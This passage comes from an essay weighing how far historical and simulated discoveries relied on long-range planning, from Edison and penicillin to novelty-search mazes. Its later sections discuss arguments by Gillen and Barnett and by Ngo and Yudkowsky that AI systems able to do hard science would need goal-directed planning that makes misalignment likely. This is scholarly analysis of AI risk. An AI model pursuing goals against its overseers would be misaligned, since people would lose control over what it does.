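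The 62% figure is weak evidence of whether the researchers had a practical goal, though supporters of basic research have often used it to argue for more funding. Comroe and Dripps counted research as basic if its aim was to find the mechanism behind an effect, even if the researcher was studying patients in order to treat them. Only 41% of the articles had no clinical orientation. The other 59% did, so at least 21% of all the articles were both basic and clinically oriented.

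The study has also proved hard to repeat. Grant, Green and Mason (2010), in *From bedside to bench*, tried to apply the method to the intensive care of newborn babies and concluded that it was not repeatable, reliable or valid. They then used publication databases to trace the research behind five major advances, and classified between 2% and 21% of it as basic. They warn against reading too much into these figures. The change of method probably explains part of the gap between these figures and Comroe and Dripps's, because a database search picks up much routine clinical work that Comroe and Dripps would not have considered essential.

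These studies recorded whether research had a practical purpose, which doesn't measure planning directly, because a scientist can plan for years without a practical purpose. Krebs's work on urea would count as non-mission research in TRACES, although he had a stated question and chose his experiments to answer it. Testing filaments for Edison would count as mission-oriented, even if the technician doing it never planned past the next day. The studies are better evidence about whole chains of discovery. The people who did the early work behind an innovation often didn't foresee it, so in those cases nobody could have planned the chain from the beginning.

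These counts also work backwards from successes, so they leave out directed and undirected research that led nowhere. Project Hindsight offers a partial check, because other agencies and industry had provided about 40% of the relevant research money but only about 5% of the knowledge the weapons used. An organisation seems to get more use from research it directs towards its own needs. But the other funders were not trying to improve weapons, so this doesn't show that their research was less useful overall.

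### Counting lucky accidents

Another approach is to count discoveries that involved serendipity. Yaqub divided the examples from Merton's archive into four types and named them after Walpole, Merton, the science administrator Vannevar Bush and the economist Paula Stephan.

| Type | What the researcher was looking for | What the finding did | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | The answer to a specific problem | Solved a different problem | Eduard Buchner wanted to extract proteins for immunisation and found that yeast extract could ferment sugar without whole cells |
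| Mertonian | The answer to a specific problem | Solved that problem by an unexpected route | Fumes from spilled mercury produced the photographic image Louis Daguerre had sought for years |
| Bushian | Nothing specific | Solved an existing problem | Constantin Fahlberg was studying the general properties of sugar when he noticed a sweet taste on his hands, which led to saccharin |
| Stephanian | Nothing specific | Solved a problem that came up later | Édouard Bénédictus dropped a flask that cracked but held together, and later used the effect to make safety glass |

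He also distinguishes four ways serendipity happens. A researcher may be following a theory, as Ehrlich was when he tested hundreds of compounds, or may be observant, as Richet was. The finding may also come from a mistake, such as Daguerre's spill, or from a network of people. In an example of the last, measles broke out among Indian monkeys and polio vaccine makers switched to African ones, which eventually led Arnold Levine to a tumour-suppressing gene.

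Because targeted searches produce two of the four types, Yaqub concludes that serendipity does not necessarily strengthen the case for basic research or weaken the case for targeted research. A funder who wants more discoveries like Buchner's could pay for targeted projects and let the researchers change direction.

Yaqub then started a project to measure how often this happens. The project follows biomedical grants to the publications and patents that come out of them, according to the University of Sussex's *Serendipity in research and innovation*. The European Research Council's *Looking for one thing* (2017) reports a preliminary finding that results differ from proposals "quite often", but gives no percentage.

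Even a precise percentage would not show how often targeted research misses its target. The Council gives the example of Yael Hanein, who used carbon nanotubes to build an artificial retina, as she had planned. Her work also led to a thin electrode, worn like a tattoo, that records muscle movements. Comparing her proposal with her results would show a surprise, even though she achieved her goal.

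Two broader estimates of serendipity are fairly close. *Scientific Creativity*, a review, cites analyses in which chance played a significant part in about 25% of discoveries. Alexander Krauss's *Predictable serendipity* (2026) estimates that about one in six major discoveries had a reported serendipitous moment. Krauss's sample is large, with more than 750 discoveries, but it consists of famous successes. According to *Redefining the scientific method*, 533 of them won Nobel Prizes and the others come from seven textbooks that list the greatest scientists.

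Partly accidental discoveries are also hard to classify in a yes-or-no count. *On serendipity in science* (Copeland, 2019) discusses the bacterium that causes stomach ulcers. The pathologist Robin Warren noticed it in stomach samples when doctors thought that bacteria could not live there. He and Barry Marshall then tried repeatedly to grow it, leaving each culture for two days, and succeeded only when a busy schedule and a four-day weekend meant that the cultures were left for five. A deliberate investigation connected these two accidents, but a coder would probably call the whole discovery serendipitous.

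Copeland also points out that people can recognise serendipity only after the result has proved valuable. Surprises are much more common than serendipitous discoveries, and about half the results Dunbar's biologists discussed were surprises of some kind. The five in six of Krauss's discoveries that were not classed as serendipitous were not necessarily planned either, because a scientist can explore without a prediction and find something interesting without anyone calling it an accident.

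### Penicillin

Accident explains only part of the history of penicillin, a standard example of serendipity. In 1928 Alexander Fleming came back from holiday to find that a mould had contaminated one of his dishes and was killing the bacteria around it. Copeland mentions other luck, including an open door to a stairwell and favourable changes in the London weather. John Tyndall had described moulds killing bacteria in the 1870s, so *Scientific Creativity* overstates its case when it argues that Fleming would have had no reason to try this deliberately because nobody knew it was possible. Fleming was also interested in antibacterial substances and had already discovered one, lysozyme, so he was well prepared to notice what the mould was doing. He did not, however, turn it into a usable drug.

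Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford purified penicillin and began treating patients in 1941. To mass-produce it, researchers then needed a mould with a higher yield. They collected hundreds of samples from far away, but a better one came from a mouldy cantaloupe that a laboratory assistant, Mary Hunt, picked up at a local market. This was another accident, but it happened during a search for this kind of mould.

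Penicillin also showed other researchers that a microbe could supply a drug, so they could plan searches for more such drugs. Selman Waksman's group at Rutgers University found streptomycin in 1943 by systematically testing soil microbes.

### New instruments

In *Predictable serendipity*, Krauss argues that most supposedly lucky discoveries happened because someone used a powerful new tool for the first time. An improved microscope revealed cells, for example, and a discharge tube revealed X-rays. Such discoveries tend to follow soon after the tool appears, and other researchers with the same tool could have made them.

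This is a useful correction to stories about lone geniuses, but two of Krauss's examples fit it poorly. Physicists had been using the relevant kind of discharge tube for about twenty years before Röntgen noticed X-rays in 1895. In the other example, Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz were already using a spectrograph to look for planets and other small companions of stars when they detected the first planet around a star like the sun. The planet's four-day orbit surprised them much more than its existence did.

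The argument also does not establish whether the toolmakers were planning. Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, examines this question for the ten tools that contributed to the most Nobel Prize-winning discoveries. Most of their inventors wanted to overcome a specific limit of an existing tool. Theodor Svedberg built the ultracentrifuge because his microscope could not measure small particles well enough. His student Arne Tiselius then found that the ultracentrifuge could not separate proteins well, and developed electrophoresis, which separates them with an electric field. Charles Townes was an exception because he had no specific application in mind for the maser, the forerunner of the laser.

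Svedberg and Tiselius planned, but only fairly short-term. They set out to fix a problem they already had and could not have foreseen most of the later uses of their tools. Six of the ten tools cost less than $1,000 to develop in today's money, so an inventor did not need a distant goal to justify the expense. Large instruments are different. Physicists built LIGO, a pair of detectors thousands of kilometres apart, specifically to find gravitational waves, which required measuring a change in distance of a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton. They found the waves in 2015, in a discovery that depended on a new tool and was also thoroughly planned.

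An expensive instrument built for a specific purpose can still produce an unplanned result. According to NCSE's *The Nobel Prizes for Serendipity*, physicists built the Kamioka Observatory in Japan to find out whether protons decay. They had to filter out signals from particles called neutrinos as noise. They later realised that these signals were interesting in themselves, and the work led to the discovery that neutrinos have mass.

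The astronomer Andrew Fabian thinks this pattern is common in his field. In *Serendipity in Astronomy* (2009), he argues that astronomers generally find new things when they explore new parts of "discovery space", such as wavelengths nobody has observed before. Centauri Dreams' *The Pursuit of Serendipity* (2009) quotes his remark that people remember telescopes mostly for accidental discoveries rather than the purposes that justified building them. Fabian therefore favours general-purpose observatories. Building one takes a great deal of planning, but astronomers can't work out where to point it from a goal as vague as "finding something new".

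### Discoveries made more than once

If several people make the same discovery independently, no single person's plan was necessary for it. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They thought discoveries become more or less inevitable once a culture has the knowledge they depend on. Robert Merton later studied 264 of these "multiples" and argued that they are the normal pattern. Many discoveries that seem to have one author may be multiples too, because scientists often abandon their work when they learn that someone else has already made the discovery.

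This suggests that an individual's plan often affects when a discovery happens more than whether it happens. But the discoverers may still have needed to plan. Two people may reach the same result because both are working systematically on a problem everyone in their field knows about.

Multiples may not even show that a discovery was inevitable. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples. The expected number of apples that exactly n people reach for is about

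1,000 × e⁻¹ ÷ n!

The table compares this with Merton's multiples.

| Number of people | Apples expected | Merton's multiples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 17 |

Price's model matches Merton's counts very closely for small groups, even though nobody in the orchard plans anything and all the apples are equally ripe. The match is partly luck, because Price chose the numbers of people and apples and Merton's discoveries were not a random sample. Still, the model shows that many multiples could arise by chance if enough people are searching. It predicts too few multiples with five or more discoverers, perhaps because some problems attract far more attention than others.

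It is also unclear how many multiples are really the same discovery. The sociologist Susan Cozzens, cited by Yaqub, suggested that the category may partly result from how scientists settle priority disputes, since they have to decide how similar two discoveries are. In 1959 Kuhn examined twelve people who had a claim to discovering the conservation of energy, and found that many of them had worked on different problems and said different things. Their work looked like one discovery only after later physicists had combined it.

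The electric light raises the same difficulty. Swan and Edison both made carbon-filament lamps, but if the discovery was an affordable lighting system, Edison has a much stronger claim to sole credit, and his plan matters much more.

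## When looking ahead helps: the cases compared

Counts of discoveries show how often people had a practical purpose or a stroke of luck, but they show little about what difference looking ahead made. The individual cases are better evidence of that, and the table answers the same five questions about each.

| Case | What they named in advance | Furthest look ahead | What survived of the plan | What came from chance, tools or others | Who held the plan |
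|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edison's light | An affordable replacement for gas | A high-voltage generator, before there was a durable lamp to run on it | The goal and the gas model, but not platinum | Lampblack from telephone work | Edison |
| The Wrights' aeroplane | Controlled, powered flight | Wind-tunnel tables for a later glider | The goal and the emphasis on control, but not Lilienthal's tables | Chanute's trussed biplane | The two brothers |
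| Fermat's Last Theorem | An exact statement | A student's two-year result, useful only if the main argument worked | The goal and the use of Galois representations | Papers by Flach and Mazur; Taylor's help | Wiles |
| Finite simple groups | A complete list, contents unknown | A technique from 1969 for a programme announced in 1972 | The overall division, with shortcuts past many steps | New sporadic groups; Aschbacher's theorems | Gorenstein, with no authority over the others |
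| Planck's formula | A formula, but no new physics | A model meant to explain irreversibility | The search for a formula, but not the original aim | Berlin measurements; Boltzmann's method | Planck |
| General relativity | Requirements for a theory | Little beyond the next equations to test | Most of the requirements | Grossmann's geometry | Einstein |
| Fuchsian functions | An advance on certain equations | The properties a series would need | The topic, but not the first conjecture | Sudden ideas; a prize question | Poincaré |
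| The urea cycle | A question about the steps to urea | A short series of experiments | The question, but few of the experiments | Warburg's tissue slices; the ornithine surprise | Krebs |
| Dunbar's laboratories | A difficult problem | Usually one experiment or a short series | Fewer than half the predictions | Colleagues' reasoning in meetings | Directors for the year, researchers for the week |
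| Background radiation, Princeton | Radiation from a hot early universe | A receiver to look for it | The goal, but hardly the theory behind it | News from Holmdel | Dicke's group |
| Background radiation, Bell Laboratories | Nothing of the kind | A reference source for a later measurement | The checks, but not their expected result | A disused satellite antenna; Princeton's explanation | Penzias and Wilson |
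| Navier–Stokes, 2026 | An exact problem | Unknown | The policy of backing whatever showed progress | Earlier work on forced flows, to an unknown extent | OpenAI staff and, to an unknown extent, the agents |

Long plans held up best for Edison's lighting system, the Wrights' aeroplane and the classification of the finite simple groups. In each case, people could say in advance what success would look like, and could divide the work into parts and finish them separately. In most of the other cases, the discoverers kept one aim for years but planned a few steps at a time.

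Wiles is the main exception. He had the most exact goal of any individual in the table but could not foresee most of his route, so knowing what success looks like is not enough to plan how to reach it. He could not divide the proof into parts until he had found most of them. Langley is a different kind of exception, because he planned his way towards a clear goal and still failed.

Once a problem has been solved, it is also easier to see that it could be divided. Hindsight isn't the whole explanation, since Cayley divided the aeroplane into functions a century before the Wrights flew and Gorenstein published his programme years before the proof. But a dozen mostly famous cases can only suggest a pattern. Researchers who study search can vary a problem and count the failures, and their results help explain why the pattern might hold.

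### Stepping stones and mazes

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, the AI researchers Stanley and Lehman (2015) argue that great achievements become less likely when people aim at them, because the "stepping stones" that lead to an ambitious objective seldom resemble it. Early computers, for example, needed vacuum tubes, which engineers had developed for radio. Someone thinking only about computation would have had no reason to work on them.

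*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) supports this with evidence from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing among variations and published the results for others to continue. Visitors produced recognisable cars, faces and butterflies, but the pictures they were bred directly from usually looked like something else. When researchers set finished pictures as targets, the same software could not breed them again effectively.

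In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested the argument on simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steers each robot, using sensors that detect nearby walls and the direction of the goal. An evolutionary program keeps a population of 250 robots, breeds new networks from the highest-scoring ones with random changes, and repeats. In the objective-driven version, a robot scores more the closer it finishes to the goal. In novelty search, it scores more the further it finishes from the nearest places where other robots have finished. The program keeps an archive of unusual finishing points, so a robot scores little for finishing near a place that others have already reached. Novelty search uses the goal only to check whether a robot has arrived.

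| Maze | Runs solved by novelty search | Runs solved by scoring distance to the goal | Runs solved by random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |

The hard maze has dead ends that come close to the goal, so a robot has to move away from the goal before it can reach it. Selecting robots by the distance score worked no better in this maze than picking them at random. In the medium maze, novelty search and the distance score both always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and the distance score about 56,000.

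Novelty search lost nearly all its advantage when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, because robots could then score well by wandering in new directions outside the maze. They also tested 360 random mazes separately. Novelty search solved more of these than the alternatives did, but no method reliably solved many mazes whose shortest path was longer than 80 squares.

### From mazes to science

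The maze experiment is good evidence against following a score that misrepresents how far there is to go. The straight-line distance to the goal doesn't account for the walls. Similarly, early aviators could learn little from the length of a flight about which part of a glider was at fault. But people can also use a goal by working out what it requires. Someone with a map of the maze could trace the route back from the exit, and would follow it even where it led away from the exit.

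Lehman and Stanley say that their task is not pathfinding. The program searches for a network that can steer the robot, and it cannot predict how changing one connection will change where the robot ends up. The result therefore applies best to people who can't predict what their changes will do.

Their example of a Chinese finger trap shows the difference. The trap is a woven tube that grips harder when you pull your fingers apart and lets go when you push them together. Someone who understands the weave pushes in order to get free, even though pushing looks like a step backwards if you measure progress by how close your fingers are to being free.

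The claim about stepping stones holds better for steps far back in a discovery's history than for recent ones. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* proposes that almost nobody who invented a prerequisite of a major invention had that invention in mind. This fits the theory of elliptic curves, the antenna at Holmdel and Warburg's tissue slices. It also fits the book's own example of the engine, whose first inventors were not thinking of aeroplanes. But the Wrights took the existing idea of an engine and planned and built their own for the aeroplane.

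Stanley and Lehman accept that objectives work when they are modest, meaning about one stepping stone away. In *Review Essay*, the blogger kingcnut considers the moon landings as a counterexample and replies that NASA could break many of the steps into engineering problems. Nobody could have done that in 1865, when Jules Verne imagined firing people into space from a cannon. This reply fits the pattern in the table, but it also makes the argument harder to test, because if a goal counts as modest whenever people manage to plan their way to it, no planned success can be a counterexample.

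### When the best next step teaches nothing

A researcher can also go wrong by choosing every experiment for what it will show immediately. In *Capability-Gated Planning*, Hassoon and Dredze (2026) study problems in which the best measurement requires first building a tool, and building it reveals nothing about the question. In their basic model, the planner wants to learn a hidden yes-or-no fact using as few resources as possible. It can repeat a weak test or build a chain of tools that leads to an exact test.

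Suppose a researcher thinks a cell is equally likely to contain a certain structure or not, and wants to be 99% sure which is true. A crude test costs 1 unit and is right 55% of the time. One look through a microscope also costs 1 unit and would settle the question, but the researcher must first spend 10 units on a lens-grinding machine and 10 on the microscope, for a total of 21 units.

The crude test would work too if its errors were independent. Each result changes the odds by a factor of 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.22. The researcher needs odds of 99 to 1, so one answer must lead by 23 results. The correct answer's lead grows by an average of 0.1 results per test (0.55 − 0.45), so this takes about 225 tests.

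A researcher who always picks the action with the most immediate information per unit of effort will take the slow route. It takes 1 bit to settle the question. The first crude test provides about 0.007 bits, and building the grinding machine provides none. Repeating the crude test still provides a little information, so the researcher never starts building. Someone who looked three steps ahead would see that 21 units of effort yield the whole bit, which is about 0.048 bits per unit, more than six times as much as the crude test.

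| Accuracy of the crude test | Lead needed for 99% confidence | Average cost of crude tests alone | Cost of building the microscope and looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 115 | About 5,600 | 21 |
| 55% | 23 | About 225 | 21 |
| 60% | 12 | About 59 | 21 |
| 75% | 5 | About 10 | 21 |

With a 75% accurate test, building the microscope would be a waste. Looking ahead helps here only if the direct route is bad enough.

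Hassoon and Dredze prove that for any fixed number of steps this kind of planner looks ahead, some problem will make it spend any given multiple of the lowest possible cost, however large. This happens when the chain of tools leading to the exact test extends even slightly beyond the planner's lookahead and the crude test is weak enough.

They also ran simulations in which a planner had to identify part of a hidden logic circuit and needed two tools, costing 3 units each, to measure it well. Their planner, CG-Plan, works out which tools the question requires and compares the cost of building them with the cost of testing directly. It solved all 100 problems at an average cost of 9.2 units. A planner that maximised immediate information built no tools and solved none of the problems within its budget of 30 units. When direct tests were informative enough, both planners succeeded without building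 anything.

Hassoon and Dredze acknowledge that the theorem does not show how often scientists face such problems. CG-Plan also starts with a correct list of which tools make which measurements possible, and scientists seldom have one. The wind tunnel and the reference source at Bell Laboratories were such tools, but each was only a step or two from the measurement it made possible. The discoverers also adopted many tools that other people had built for other reasons, which the model leaves out. Stanley and Lehman's argument helps explain where those tools come from. It doesn't explain how a researcher should decide which missing tool to build, because a useless tool is as novel as a useful one. In one of Hassoon and Dredze's tests, a planner that acted at random a tenth of the time built 24 tools on average, most of them irrelevant, and never reached the answer.

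The value of foresight also varies between fields. In *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2017) modelled innovation as collecting components and counting what can be made from them. They applied this to words made from letters, recipes made from ingredients, and software products made from software tools. With all 381 ingredients, a cook can make 7,950 recipes that use cayenne and 4,801 that use cocoa. With a third of the ingredients, the cook can make only about 40 of the cayenne recipes but 86 of the cocoa ones, because cayenne recipes tend to need more ingredients. A short-sighted cook would therefore buy cocoa first, while a cook planning for a full kitchen would start with cayenne.

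The short-sighted strategy at first produced twice as many recipes as the far-sighted one, but later the far-sighted strategy produced twice as many. In software, the short-sighted strategy's early advantage was about tenfold, though the far-sighted strategy still did better later. With letters, the two strategies hardly differed. Fink and colleagues suggest that a component whose value appears late will look like serendipity to anyone who did not foresee it. But their most far-sighted strategy chooses components by how useful they will be in the complete collection, and a scientist has no complete list of future discoveries.

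### The aim and the next step

Looking further ahead can make decisions worse when the predictions are poor. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, using planners that had to learn from limited data how actions worked in small artificial worlds. Rewards about 100 steps away still counted towards the final result, but planners with little data did better when they looked less far ahead. The best planning horizon grew as they got more data. A planner that looks further ahead has more policies to choose from, so with few observations it is more likely to pick one that only looks good because of errors in the data.

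Later work supports this. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) found that a shorter horizon may help especially when a planner can see only part of its situation. *HaM-World* (2026) tested a planner with a learned model on four simulated control tasks and found that it did best when it looked 6 to 14 steps ahead. At 20 steps, its results on three of the tasks were 9% to 86% worse than at its usual setting of 6.

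This helps explain why Edison could plan far ahead for his lighting system but hardly at all for its filament. He could calculate how a lamp's resistance would affect the cost of copper, but not which plant fibre would last. It also fits the biologists Dunbar studied, whose predictions often failed and who seldom planned more than a few experiments at a time.

A discovery therefore has two horizons, which people can easily confuse when they ask whether it was planned. The horizon of the aim is how far off the intended result is. The horizon of the steps is how far ahead someone looks when choosing what to do next. Wiles and Krebs each kept one aim throughout but looked only a short way ahead when choosing their steps.

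A distant aim can guide short steps only if it gives people some way to compare them. The planners that Jiang and colleagues studied could collect rewards along the way, but work on a proof or an aeroplane may bring none until it is nearly finished. In such cases, people can sometimes reason from the goal to a test they can use sooner. With Edison's figure of about 100 ohms for the resistance, Batchelor could judge a filament in one night, though the power station it was meant for opened three years later.

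CG-Plan succeeded in a similar way. In Hassoon and Dredze's tests, it compared only the possible next actions, but it scored each one by an estimate of how much work remained, including the tools still missing. The program that bred the maze robots also scored each candidate by its distance from the goal, but that score ignored the walls.

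## Whether human discovery shows what AI science requires

In simulations, planners do well when they score each step by how much work remains, and Edison, the Wrights and Wiles worked in a similar way. This doesn't show that an AI system would have to. People may plan because science requires it, or because they have limited memory and short careers.

### The argument from hard tasks

In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training*, Gillen and Barnett argue mainly from the nature of the task, and much less from how human scientists think. Their argument has four steps:

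1. People can specify hard science only by its outcome, such as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed.
2. The obstacles are new and varied, so nobody can list them beforehand.
3. Working out a response when an obstacle appears takes less computation than preparing a response to every possible obstacle. Prepared responses also fail when an entirely new kind of obstacle turns up.
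4. A system that reaches the outcome anyway must have some means of recognising which actions lead to it.

The conclusion is about behaviour, and Gillen and Barnett expect the inside of such a system to be a mess. They do not claim that it would plan perfectly or use any means necessary, and it could follow constraints such as a rule against killing. They treat consequentialism as a matter of degree. For example, a walking robot that recovers from a gentle poke but not from a fall can overcome only some unexpected obstacles.

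The third step depends more on the obstacles being new than on their number. Suppose a project meets ten obstacles in a row, each of which could take any of twenty forms. There are about ten trillion (20¹⁰) possible sequences, far too many to prepare for one by one. But if the system can deal with each obstacle separately, it needs only twenty stored responses.

General rules can also handle some obstacles that nobody foresaw, as KEKADA's did when experiments gave surprising results. Gillen and Barnett plausibly argue that fixed rules of thumb become less reliable as obstacles become more varied. But there are options between looking up a prepared answer and calculating every step from a distant goal.

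### Their historical examples

Gillen and Barnett use history mainly to show that scientists must acquire new facts and skills as they work. They say that scientists on the Manhattan Project had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to estimate quantities that are hard to calculate. But the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam later traced the idea to a question that occurred to him while he was convalescing and playing solitaire in 1946, after the first atomic bombs had exploded. The theory of shock waves, which Gillen and Barnett also mention, is a better example because the bomb's designers needed it.

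The project as a whole fits their argument well. Its leaders could describe the outcome but not the steps, and the staff had to solve problems nobody had faced before. But because the plan was the institution's, the project is weaker evidence about how individual scientists must think.

Their other main example is the work of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who discovered how nerve cells produce electrical signals. Most nerve fibres are too thin to hold an electrode, but some squid have very large ones. Once scientists knew this, they could measure the voltage across the membrane of a single fibre, and these measurements led to the mechanism. Gillen and Barnett conclude that an AI system would need to direct its own learning, because each discovery depends on earlier ones.

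The case shows that discoveries depend on one another, but one person need not direct the whole chain. The zoologist J. Z. Young had drawn attention to the giant fibres in the 1930s, and Hodgkin and Huxley saw how they could use them, much as Krebs did with Warburg's tissue slices. The history of integration, another of the paper's examples, fits central direction even less well. Newton and Leibniz connected it with differentiation in the seventeenth century, and Bernhard Riemann gave it a rigorous definition in the nineteenth, but nobody planned that sequence.

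### What each case supports

The cases in earlier sections bear on different parts of the argument.

| Case | What it supports | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Edison's light | People can state an outcome before they know the steps | The idea that every step needs foresight, since he found filaments by trial |
| The Wrights' aeroplane | New obstacles, such as the missing lift, require new responses | Little |
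| Fermat's Last Theorem | Every step of the argument | Little |
| Finite simple groups | A shared goal can guide many people's work | The idea that every contributor must plan for the final outcome |
| Planck's formula | Scientists work out responses as results arrive | The idea that people can specify major advances beforehand |
| General relativity | A list of requirements can do the work of a stated outcome | Little, although one requirement was mistaken |
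| Fuchsian functions | A goal can make an unplanned idea useful | The idea that people find each response by deliberately looking for it |
| The urea cycle | Nobody could have prepared for the effect of ornithine | The need for a lasting goal, since KEKADA discarded its goals and still found the cycle |
| Dunbar's laboratories | Detailed long plans would soon be out of date | The idea that one mind must work out each response |
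| Background radiation | The Princeton group could say what it was looking for | The need for a stated outcome, since Penzias and Wilson had a different one |
| Navier–Stokes, 2026 | People could give AI agents an exact outcome | Unclear, because most of the agents' reasoning is unpublished |

Unsought discoveries limit the argument but do not refute it. Nobody in 1963 could have asked an AI system to find the source of a noise that no one had heard. Anyone who commissions research has to describe what they want, so the argument applies best to science that people can commission. Nobody could have commissioned quantum mechanics or modern microbiology, two of Gillen and Barnett's own examples.

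### Proving theorems and designing experiments

In September 2021 two AI researchers, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, debated what science requires. Yudkowsky argued that human mathematics depends heavily on goals, since people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. But he thought an AI system might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. It could combine a broad memory of fairly shallow patterns with a very deep search. Something would have to direct the search, but that part of the system might not need to reason about itself.

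Yudkowsky thought natural science would be harder. A computer can check a proof, whereas people may have to understand and judge a scientific answer. The system must also form hypotheses about the real world and design experiments to test them. Designing an experiment is planning, because the scientist looks for a set-up whose result will depend on which hypothesis is true. Some of Klahr and Dunbar's students did this with the toy tank. A system that only analysed data from a particle collider that other people had built and run would not need to design experiments. Yudkowsky accepted that such a system might be less dangerous, but he doubted that anyone could use it to prevent a catastrophe.

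Ngo replied that evolution had optimised human brains very little for science, and much more for surviving and gaining influence over other people. An AI system trained on science might therefore surpass human scientists without matching them at pursuing goals in the world. He also thought that the ability to reason about causes and effects comes in degrees. A system might run an experiment for a few days but lose track of its purpose over a month, if its training had never rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky thought the amount of causal reasoning mattered less than the abilities behind it. He said that someone who could make one mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would not be far from making a great many.

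The human cases support Yudkowsky on experiments, because Krebs, Dunbar's biologists, and Penzias and Wilson all chose measurements for what they could learn from the results. The cases also support Ngo's point about degree, because most of the plans covered only a few steps. But they can't show whether the ability to plan over a short range can exist without the ability to plan over a long one, since every scientist in them had both. The AI proofs of 2026 are better evidence for Yudkowsky's concession about theorems, though what OpenAI and others have published doesn't show whether the systems relied on broad memory and deep search.

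### Demands of the task and limits of the solver

Some requirements of scientific discovery come from the task itself, so they apply to both humans and machines. The number of possible paths grows so quickly that even a huge increase in computing power lets an unguided search look only a few steps further ahead. Any solver therefore needs a way to tell promising steps from useless ones. Fast thinking also can't replace a missing measurement. A machine would need data from inside a nerve fibre, just as Hodgkin and Huxley did.

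A solver can recognise a promising step without predicting where it leads, as the physics experts Larkin studied often did. A model trained on millions of solved problems may recognise steps that a person would have to plan. In that case, people did some of the planning when they wrote the solutions.

Other features of human planning come from human limits. Subgoals help people with small working memories keep track of a long problem. Wiles could pursue only one main approach at a time, so choosing arithmetic over analysis was a serious gamble, but an AI developer can assign different approaches to different copies of a model. Edison had to impress investors as well as build a lamp, whereas an AI system might not have to raise its own money. A scientist may also work harder because life is short. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) includes this among the motives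 an artificial scientist might lack.

Searching in parallel helps less if every searcher has similar ideas. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 leading models published papers and asked for new hypotheses to extend the work. In materials science, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6. The figures for biology were 2.6 and 3.1. The experiment compared the models only with one another, so it doesn't show whether ten human scientists would have produced more distinct ideas.

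As Bisht and colleagues point out, journals also leave out most failed experiments and much practical knowledge, such as which published procedures don't work as described. They cite a study in which a model trained on unpublished failures chose better conditions for making certain crystals than experienced chemists did. AI systems could therefore learn some of this if laboratories recorded it.

A community can hold a plan that none of its members holds. Some of the mathematicians who helped classify the finite simple groups worked only on their own part, but the community behaved as if it were pursuing the whole list. Gillen and Barnett define consequentialism by behaviour, so their definition could apply to the community even if it did not apply to each member's work. The same might be true of a group of AI agents. Applying the definition to groups makes their conclusion easier to defend,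 but less informative about what happens inside any one agent.

### Discovery without a particular kind of thinking

In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman argue that some philosophers have mistaken common features of human discovery for requirements of discovery in general. These philosophers think a discoverer needs competence in a field, awareness of their own limitations, or broad knowledge. Duede and Friedman instead define a discovery by what it achieves, which is either revealing a gap in knowledge or filling one.

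One of their examples is Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who in 1967 was a second-year doctoral student monitoring a new radio telescope. She noticed "scruff" on the charts that did not behave like the rest of the sky. She couldn't explain it, but she kept collecting data, and the source turned out to be the first known pulsar. Her case shows that a discoverer need not know what she has found, but it is weaker evidence against planning, because she collected the extra data to find out more about the signal.

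Their AI example concerns packing items into as few bins as possible when the items arrive one at a time. A standard rule puts each item where it will leave the least space. Researchers used a language model and an evolutionary method like AlphaEvolve's to search for a better rule. After about a million cycles, they had a rule that on average beat the standard ones by packing tightly without leaving small, unusable gaps. The procedure did not require planning beyond the next revision.

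Duede and Friedman mainly ask when an AI system deserves to be called a discoverer. Their examples make it hard to maintain that all discovery requires the same kind of cognition. Duede and Friedman say much less about the long projects Gillen and Barnett have in mind, in which nobody can score the intermediate steps.

Other systems also make discoveries without long plans. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained language models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and DNA changes with specified effects. They counted a proposal as a discovery if it matched a result too recent for the model to have seen. Models made more discoveries when a larger share of the facts in their training data appeared only once. A large share suggests that many other facts remain unseen, so a well-calibrated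 model gives more probability to statements it has not seen.

Many of those statements will be false. If the model's plausible new proposals have an average probability γ of being true, it should produce γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every false proposal. That means one discovery per error at 50%, and one per nine errors at 10%. So someone has to test the proposals, and in these experiments people had also chosen the target properties. The study is good evidence that a system can make a single useful guess without planning a series of steps, but it doesn't show that guessing would be enough for a project in which each result determines the next question.

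### Choosing what to work on

Krebs and Einstein chose their own problems, but AI systems mostly work on problems that people give them. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies for the latest results. The historian Benjamin Breen finds much the same in his own field. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026), he says that models do best when experts have already identified the problems and can clearly prove or disprove a solution.

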